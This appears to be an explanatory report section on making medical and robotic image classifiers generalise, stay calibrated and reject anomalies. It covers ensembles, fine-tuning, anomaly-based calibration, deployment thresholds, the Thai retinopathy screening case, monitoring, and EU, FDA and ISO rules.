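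### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same task from different random starting points and averages their softmax probabilities. If three retina classifiers each give 90% confidence to "healthy" for an ordinary image, the average is also 90%. If an image shows an unlisted disease, they may each give 90% to a different class and 5% to each of the other two. The average is then 33% for every class, so a confidence threshold would reject the image. The method fails if all three networks have learned the same shortcut and make the same confident mistake.

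Averaging the predictions of several networks can improve accuracy because the networks often make different errors. In the dermatology study, combining five models improved both accuracy on known conditions and detection of unseen ones.

The effect on calibration is more complicated. Roschewitz and colleagues cite earlier studies that disagree about whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members. The arithmetic suggests why. If p_mc is the probability that network m gives to class c, and there are M networks, then:

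max_c [(1/M) Σ_m p_mc] ≤ (1/M) Σ_m max_c p_mc

An ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members. This helps when the members are overconfident, as they often are under shift. But if the members are already well calibrated, an ensemble that is more accurate and less confident than they are becomes underconfident. This is probably why Roschewitz and colleagues got different results depending on whether they corrected the members or the average.

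In 2025 tests on realistic shifts, ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, regardless of the correction method. Their main drawback is that five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. A version that averages five final layers on one shared network needs less computation, but it helped only partly with cloudy satellite images.

### Fine-tuning a large pretrained network

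Fine-tuning starts with a network already trained on a very large collection of images. Developers replace its final layer with one for their own classes and continue training on their data, usually in small steps so that the network keeps most of what it has learned.

Fine-tuning has the broadest support for improving all three properties. In Corso and colleagues' tests, it improved all three on every task. In Roschewitz and colleagues' more recent tests, fine-tuned networks were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch with every correction method. Ensembles of fine-tuned networks had the best calibration overall.

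This result and the finding that fine-tuning made CLIP's calibration worse can both hold, because the studies used different comparisons. Oh and colleagues compared fine-tuned CLIP with CLIP before fine-tuning, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues compared fine-tuned networks with ones trained from scratch. A fine-tuned network can be less well calibrated than the original CLIP and still better calibrated than one trained only on a hospital's own images.

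Fine-tuned networks are often large, which makes them slower and more expensive to run. On the tissue task in Corso and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning also greatly reduced resistance to deliberate attack. The gains in generalisation and anomaly detection are hard to interpret if the pretraining data included images like those in the test.

### Using an anomaly score to correct confidence

Systems that must respond quickly may have no time to run several networks. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, instead use an anomaly score to adjust the confidence of one network. They tested the method on a small robot car driving around an indoor track about 20 metres long. A classifier looks at one camera image and predicts whether the car will still be close enough to the centre of the track a set number of frames later. The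 correction works in four steps:

1. A separate network, trained on normal driving, compresses recent camera images and reconstructs them. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly.
2. The system converts the reconstruction error into a perception anomaly score, ρ. The score is 0 for an average or smaller error and 1 for an error at least two standard deviations above average.
3. The classifier assesses the current image and eight slightly altered copies, and the system averages the nine probabilities.
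4. The system divides the logit of that average by a temperature that rises with the anomaly score.

Leaving out a second score for the car's movements, the temperature is:

T = T_0 × exp(w × ρ)

T_0 is the ordinary temperature and w sets how strongly anomalies reduce confidence. If both are 1, a prediction made with 95% confidence stays at 95% when ρ = 0 but falls to about 75% when ρ = 1. Ordinary temperature scaling would apply the same correction in both cases.

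The tests used darkness, blur, disturbed steering and throttle commands, and processing delays. These are the average ECEs over the four conditions:

| Method | Average ECE under shift |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.274 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.218 |
| Best existing correction tested | 0.184 |
| Averaging the nine predictions | 0.162 |
| The same, with the perception anomaly score | 0.116 |
| The same, with both anomaly scores | 0.116 |

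The perception score reduced ECE in all four conditions, even when the fault was in the steering. Mao and colleagues explain that a steering fault soon moves the car to an unusual position, where the camera images become unfamiliar. The score for the car's movements therefore added almost nothing to calibration, although it helped detect the steering and throttle disturbances.

The method combines anomaly detection and calibration but does little for generalisation. The classifier's AUROC for separating safe from unsafe cases was 0.676 in darkness, compared with 0.944 in normal driving, and changing the temperature cannot correct the ranking among images with the same anomaly score. Lowering confidence also doesn't reject an image, so a system that encounters new classes still needs a threshold on the anomaly score to reject them.

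The corrected predictions are also not well calibrated in absolute terms. Their ECE on normal driving was 0.121, slightly higher than under shift. The test used one car on one track, which is weak evidence about road vehicles and even weaker evidence about medical images.

### Tuning to the test

Any of these methods can look better than it is if its developers train it on corruptions similar to those in the test images, or try many settings and keep the one that scores best on those images. A test on a different kind of shift can reveal either problem.

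Hendrycks and colleagues compared PixMix with four methods that add forms of noise to ImageNet training images. They tested all of them on ImageNet-C, which contains noise, and on a second set with different corruptions.

| Training | Mean corruption error, ImageNet-C | Error on different corruptions | Anomaly AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.2 | 61.0 | 79.7 |
| Speckle noise | 72.7 | 62.1 | 79.7 |
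| ANT, which learns difficult noise | 67.0 | 61.0 | 80.9 |
| EDSR, which distorts images with a randomly altered network | 65.4 | 54.7 | 71.7 |
| Noise2Net, which uses a similar network | 71.6 | 57.7 | 84.8 |
| PixMix | 65.8 | 44.3 | 85.7 |

ANT performs almost as well as PixMix on ImageNet-C, but gives no improvement over standard training on the second set of corruptions. EDSR beats PixMix on ImageNet-C, but it generalises less well to the second set and makes anomaly detection worse. Noise2Net improves on standard training in every column, but by less than PixMix.

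The second set isn't entirely independent of PixMix either. About 60% of PixMix's improvement on it comes from three of its ten corruptions, which add plasma-like patterns or regular waves. Laying artificial patterns over photographs is close to what PixMix does in training. Huang and colleagues give a change in brightness as an example of IPMix's alterations. Brightness is also one of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, although they say that IPMix's alterations do not overlap with ImageNet-C.

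Choosing settings on the test images has a subtler effect. Hendrycks and colleagues tried nine combinations of values for two PixMix settings on the CIFAR-100 corruptions. Corruption error ranged from 30.5 to 31.6, and the published combination had the lowest. The choice may have lowered PixMix's reported error by up to about one point, but it can't explain the fall from 50.0 to 30.5.

This kind of selection can matter a lot when gains are small. If nine equally good versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best will score about 1.5 points above their average, which is nearly as large as PixMix's gain in AUROC on far anomalies in the re-test.

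Mao and colleagues separated training from testing more carefully. Because their test included darkness and blur, they excluded all changes of brightness, contrast and blur from the images used to fit the effect of the anomaly scores. The altered copies that the classifier assesses while driving do vary in contrast, but they do not explain the fall in ECE from 0.162 to 0.116, because both systems in that comparison use them.

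A clinic's developers could follow the same principle by training with artificial noise, choosing settings on images from one additional camera, and reserving images from another camera and images of a disease outside the classifier's label set for a final test. If they then change the settings because of the result, those images have become tuning data, and the next test needs images from a new camera and of another disease outside the label set.

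## From test scores to a decision to deploy

A classifier that does well on images reserved for a final test may still be wrong for a particular clinic. The clinic needs to know which images it will receive, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and whether it has enough staff to read the images that the system rejects. Getting from a score to a release takes six steps:

1. Define the conditions in which the system is meant to work.
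2. List the hazards, meaning the ways in which a wrong or missing output could harm someone.
3. Choose test images that represent those conditions and hazards.
4. Set thresholds from the costs of errors and rejections.
5. Test the whole system at the site, with the people who will use it.
6. Monitor it after release, with a plan for what to do if something changes.

### Conditions, hazards and test images

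Safety engineers call the conditions a system is intended for its operational design domain. For a retina classifier, this might be photographs of adults with diabetes, taken by trained nurses with either of two cameras.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign detector to show how a system can fail inside or outside its domain. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the network may not learn the sign from only a few training images. The network may also fail to learn another European sign because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. An out-of-distribution detector that measures distance from the training images might catch the first two signs but miss the third, which could closely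 resemble those images.

The hazards then determine which test images the developers need. For the invented retina clinic, part of the list might be:

| Hazard | Possible harm | Images to test |
|---|---|---|
| A new camera hides small bleeds | Late treatment for retinopathy | Labelled images from that camera |
| A patient has an unlisted disease | A wrong label and no referral | Unlisted diseases photographed at the same clinics |
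| A photograph is dark or blurred | A wrong label, or a second trip for the patient | Every image from several ordinary working days |

As in the dermatology study, images of the unlisted diseases should come from the same clinics as the other images, so that the detector can't succeed by recognising the equipment. Developers may have to collect extra examples of rare diseases, so the test set can't show how often those diseases occur. That figure has to come from the clinic's own records.

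Hodge and colleagues recommend writing a measurable requirement for the detector at this stage. Developers can test a requirement such as "catch 90% of unlisted diseases while rejecting no more than 5% of listed ones", but not one as vague as "a robust detector".

### Thresholds and the price of a review

In the invented clinic, a rule that rejected 135 of 1,000 images let 45 wrong labels through. Suppose a stricter rule would reject 300 images and let 20 wrong labels through. Suppose also that each accepted wrong label costs $1,000 on average, including the harm to the patient, and that a doctor labels every rejected image correctly. Then:

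total cost = $1,000 × wrong labels accepted + cost of a review × images rejected

| Rule | Images rejected | Wrong labels accepted | Total if a review costs $100 | Total if a review costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 120 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Original rule | 135 | 45 | $58,500 | $72,000 |
| Stricter rule | 300 | 20 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Reject everything | 1,000 | 0 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

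The stricter rule prevents 25 more wrong labels, which saves $25,000, but it requires 165 more reviews. It therefore lowers the total cost only if a review costs less than about $152. With the same classifier and scores, the stricter rule is cheaper than the original at $100 per review but not at $200.

Doctors also make mistakes. If they mislabel 5% of the images they review, each review adds an expected cost of $50. At $100 per review, the totals become $65,250 for the original rule and $65,000 for the stricter one, so the choice between them hardly matters.

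With calibrated confidence, the clinic can apply the same reasoning to individual images. Accepting an image with confidence c has an expected cost of (1 − c) × $1,000, so the clinic should accept it when:

c > 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong label)

The cut-off is 0.90 if a review costs $100 and 0.80 if it costs $200. If the classifier is overconfident, the formula sets the cut-off too low. For example, if only 85% of the labels given with confidence 0.92 are right, accepting such an image has an expected cost of $150, yet the image is above the 0.90 cut-off and so is accepted without the $100 review.

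The hardest part is deciding how to weigh harm. A patient whose glaucoma is missed can lose their sight, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment, so the calculation needs a separate weight for each kind of error. It should also use a realistic mix of images, since thresholds chosen on one set of anomalies can lose much of their advantage on another. A clinic that can't agree on exact weights can still check whether its preferred rule stays the same across the range it considers plausible.

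### How many error-free images are enough?

Some failures are so serious that a clinic will want evidence that they hardly ever happen. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of getting n independent images right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were above this bound, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

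| Failure rate to rule out | Error-free images needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the number of images needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,700. A classifier with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 images without a failure. The bound applies only to the kind of image tested, so to show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of unlisted diseases, developers need about 300 images of unlisted diseases, and the detector must catch all of them.

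The images must also be independent. If 3,000 photographs show both eyes of 1,500 patients, and the classifier tends to fail on both eyes or neither, the number of independent cases is closer to 1,500 than to 3,000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, warns in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that ignoring such repeated measurements can make confidence intervals too narrow, and recommends allowing for them.

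The bound applies only to the source that supplied the test images, so it no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the clinic passes the 3,000-image test and then buys a camera on which the classifier fails 2% of the time. If that camera takes a tenth of the clinic's photographs, it alone adds 2 failures per 1,000 images overall, twice the bound. A software upgrade can have a similar effect, as it did in Scottish breast screening.

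The bound also stops applying if the classifier changes. The FDA asks manufacturers to report any difference between the tested and released versions, and to hide the test data from the model's developers.

Strict safety targets are impractical to test this way. The aviation target that Corso and colleagues mention, fewer than one failure in a billion hours, would require about three billion hours of testing without a failure. Engineers therefore also need other evidence, for example that an independent backup limits the harm when the classifier fails.

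### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists, including 200 retina specialists, for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time, and a program that grades retinal photographs immediately could help a screening service with so few specialists. Google developed such a program, and *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports the company's test of it on 25,326 gradable images from the national screening programme. Because the test included only gradable images, it couldn't show how often the program would reject a photograph in a clinic.

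In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics to study what happened when they used the program with patients. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the clinics were in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, and the work built on a partnership with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health.

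Before the program was introduced, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, whose answer could take weeks. The program was meant to give an answer while the patient was still there, but in the first six months it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received for not meeting its quality standard.

Many of the rejections had ordinary causes, such as room lighting. A good retinal photograph needs a wide pupil, and pupils widen in the dark, but staff could darken the screening room at only two of the eleven clinics. The program rejected photographs with some blur or a dark area, including some that nurses thought they could read themselves.

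The strict standard was a safety measure, since a program that grades poor images may miss disease. But it made more work for the nurses, who had to retake photographs while other patients waited, and repeated camera flashes are uncomfortable. If the program still rejected the image, the study's rules sent the patient to an ophthalmologist elsewhere, which could mean travelling and missing a day's work. Some nurses feared the study would cause patients needless hardship, so they discouraged them from joining.

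The share of patients with at least one rejected image may have been higher than the 21% of images rejected. Assuming one photograph of each eye per patient, it would be 21% if rejections always affected both eyes, about 38% if rejections were independent between eyes, and 42% if they never affected both.

Slow internet connections added to the delays because the program ran on a remote server. Some images took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100. A trial at the site could have revealed these problems, which no measure of generalisation, calibration or anomaly rejection would have predicted.

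Google's researchers later changed the study's rules so that eye specialists would review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. This made patients less likely to take an unnecessary trip, without any change to the network.

The program performed well on the images it graded. A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found that 79.2% of the program's positive results and 95.5% of its negative results were correct, compared with 75.6% and 92.4% for retina specialists who checked the images. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the program and the specialists may have been equally good. The study still concluded that anyone introducing such a program on a large scale must consider the clinics' workflow and surroundings.

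According to the FDA's draft guidance, rejections can also distort a comparison between two devices that use the same diagnostic model. The device that discards more images as low in quality may look more accurate because it has discarded the difficult cases. The FDA recommends a worst-case check that counts every discarded image as an error. Suppose device A rejects 25% of images and is right on 96% of the rest, while device B rejects 5% and is right on 92% of the rest. In the worst case, A is right on 72% of all images and B on 87%.

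### How people respond to confidence and abstention

The nurses' frustration shows that an abstention both passes an image to someone else and signals to the nurse that the photograph may be inadequate. She may disagree, and if she comes to think most rejections are needless, she may stop taking them seriously.

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) found that clinicians diagnosed skin images more accurately when they saw good AI predictions with a probability for each diagnosis. The least experienced clinicians gained the most. But faulty predictions misled clinicians at every level of experience. Someone who sees "melanoma, 90%" can't tell from the number whether the classifier is calibrated for that clinic's camera.

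What the system shows when it abstains can also affect how accurately people judge the case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people to judge wildlife images deferred by an AI system. People were more accurate when the system told them it had deferred but didn't show its prediction. A deferred prediction is more likely than most to be wrong, so showing it could steer people towards the error. The participants weren't clinicians, and doctors reading familiar kinds of scan might respond differently.

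Tests that assume a doctor will diagnose every rejected image correctly therefore overstate the benefit of rejection. The FDA recommends considering the performance of the "human-AI team" when a person makes the final decision. In medical imaging, researchers usually measure this with a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the device. A reader study of a classifier that abstains should include the abstentions, the time doctors spend on them and the doctors' final diagnoses.

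### Monitoring when labels arrive late

After release, the clinic may wait months to learn whether a label was right, and it may never find out for patients who don't return. Staff can still monitor the images, the confidence scores and the rejection rate.

To monitor the images, software can compare recent ones with a reference set from the site test. The comparison might use brightness, sharpness or the features inside the network. One common statistic, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is:

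D = max_x |F_new(x) − F_reference(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of images whose value on some measurement is x or less. If 70% of recent photographs and 40% of reference photographs fall below a certain brightness, D is at least 0.30. The same calculation works for confidence scores.

Each signal has a blind spot:

| What staff monitor | A change it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Images | A new camera or darker photographs | A new medical definition that changes the right label for the same image |
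| Average confidence | More images that the classifier finds difficult | Confident errors on a new camera or disease |
| Rejection rate | More blurred or unusual images | A rise in one kind of rejection that a fall in another cancels out |

A warning may also be false, because images can change in ways that don't affect the diagnosis. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A detector may raise an alarm when the robot enters a building with black ceilings, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions.

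The period over which rejections are counted also matters. Suppose a clinic receives 200 images a day and normally rejects 5% of them, or 10. The daily count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3, so staff might investigate any day with 20 or more rejections. If the true rate rises to 7.5%, the count will reach 20 on only about one day in nine. But over 20 working days, the clinic would expect 300 rejections instead of 200, far more than chance could plausibly explain. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over several time spans, since a light may fail suddenly while other changes develop over months.

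None of these signals measures accuracy, so the clinic also needs labels. The easiest to get are for rejected images, which doctors label as part of their work. These labels can mislead, because silent failures are by definition among the accepted images. The clinic should therefore send a random sample of accepted images for review. If reviewers check 100 images in a month and find no errors, that rules out only error rates above about 3%. Staff need to combine several months' results to detect rarer failures, and by then conditions may have changed again.

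The FDA suggests that a monitoring plan also cover changes in patients, disease frequency and users' behaviour, as well as faults such as missing or duplicated records. The plan should explain how the manufacturer will correct problems and inform users. However, the agency generally doesn't require such a plan for devices cleared through its 510(k) route, which compares a new device with one already on the market.

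### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Manufacturers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup and fail-safe plans.

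These requirements imply that a system must generalise, since one that fails on a new camera is neither robust nor consistent. Article 15 doesn't mention calibration or explicitly require anomaly rejection. However, recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the example of a system that safely interrupts its operation when it encounters certain anomalies or leaves its intended limits.

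Article 15 sets no numerical minimum, and its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists directly, such as certain systems for hiring or education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The Act's original list of such products includes medical devices. Road vehicles have their own approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

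The FDA's more detailed draft recommends testing how well a model withstands reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use, and reporting results by site, equipment and patient group. It lists calibration as a suitable analysis for devices that predict the course of a disease, and calibration plots for continuous risk scores. It mentions anomaly detection as a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data. Recognising an unlisted disease is a different purpose, although checks on input quality and monitoring for input shifts are related to it.

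The draft isn't binding. The FDA has made finalising it a priority for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A separate FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final and lets manufacturers describe updates in advance. A manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). This could speed up a correction for a new camera, but the updated classifier would still need fresh evidence about rare failures.

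ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, is a specification for AI in road vehicles. Its scope includes unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by hardware faults, systematic errors or "output insufficiencies" in AI components. An output can be insufficient even when nothing has broken, as when a network misreads a stop sign in fog. The term can also cover a confident label for an object outside the known classes, so the scope implicitly includes both generalisation and anomaly rejection. Calibration becomes relevant if the vehicle uses the network's confidence to decide, for example, when to slow down.

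| Text | Generalisation | Calibration | Anomaly rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Implied by robustness and consistent performance | Omitted | Implied by fail-safe plans |
| FDA draft guidance | Named as robustness to foreseeable changes | Named for some predictions and risk scores | Implied by input checks and monitoring |
| Scope of ISO/PAS 8800 | Implied by output insufficiencies | Omitted | Implied by output insufficiencies |

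A manufacturer could report a classifier's accuracy at several hospitals without reporting its expected calibration error (ECE) or its detection rate for diseases outside its classes. A hospital that needs those figures should ask for them in the purchase contract.

### Where the evidence enters a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Hodge and colleagues review how anomaly detection can support one at each stage of a system's life:

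| Stage | What anomaly detection contributes |
|---|---|
| Specification | A definition of what lies outside the intended conditions, and a measurable target for detecting it |
| Data collection | Evidence that the data cover the intended conditions and contain no foreign images |
| Training and verification | Evidence of gaps in what the model has learned, and a test that it must pass before release |
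| Operation | Alerts, a safe fallback, and a record of events that contradict the safety case |

The stages form a loop. If monitoring reveals a new kind of camera, engineers may have to revise the intended conditions, collect more data, retrain the classifier and update the safety case.

In the retina clinic, the argument might begin with the claim that the system rarely causes a patient with treatable disease to miss a referral. Generalisation tests support this claim for listed diseases, anomaly tests support it for unlisted ones, and calibration supports the choice of threshold. The clinic must then show that a doctor reads the rejected images and that patients attend their appointments. A detector that catches 90% of unlisted diseases protects fewer patients if a third of those referred never reach the hospital.

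Hodge and colleagues argue against equating "outside the training distribution" with "unsafe", because a system may handle an unfamiliar image correctly or fail on a familiar one. They also warn against treating a high score as a guarantee, since a system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious accidents in the remaining 1%. For safety-critical uses, they consider missing few anomalies more important than a high AUROC, provided that false alarms don't make the system too slow or make operators distrust it.

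Their review also finds that most research examines how anomalies affect the machine learning component rather than the whole system. Very few papers report how long detection takes, and even fewer give the worst case. A clinic can usually wait another second for an answer, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in that time. A detector that recognises every unknown object may therefore be no use for braking if it does so a second too late.
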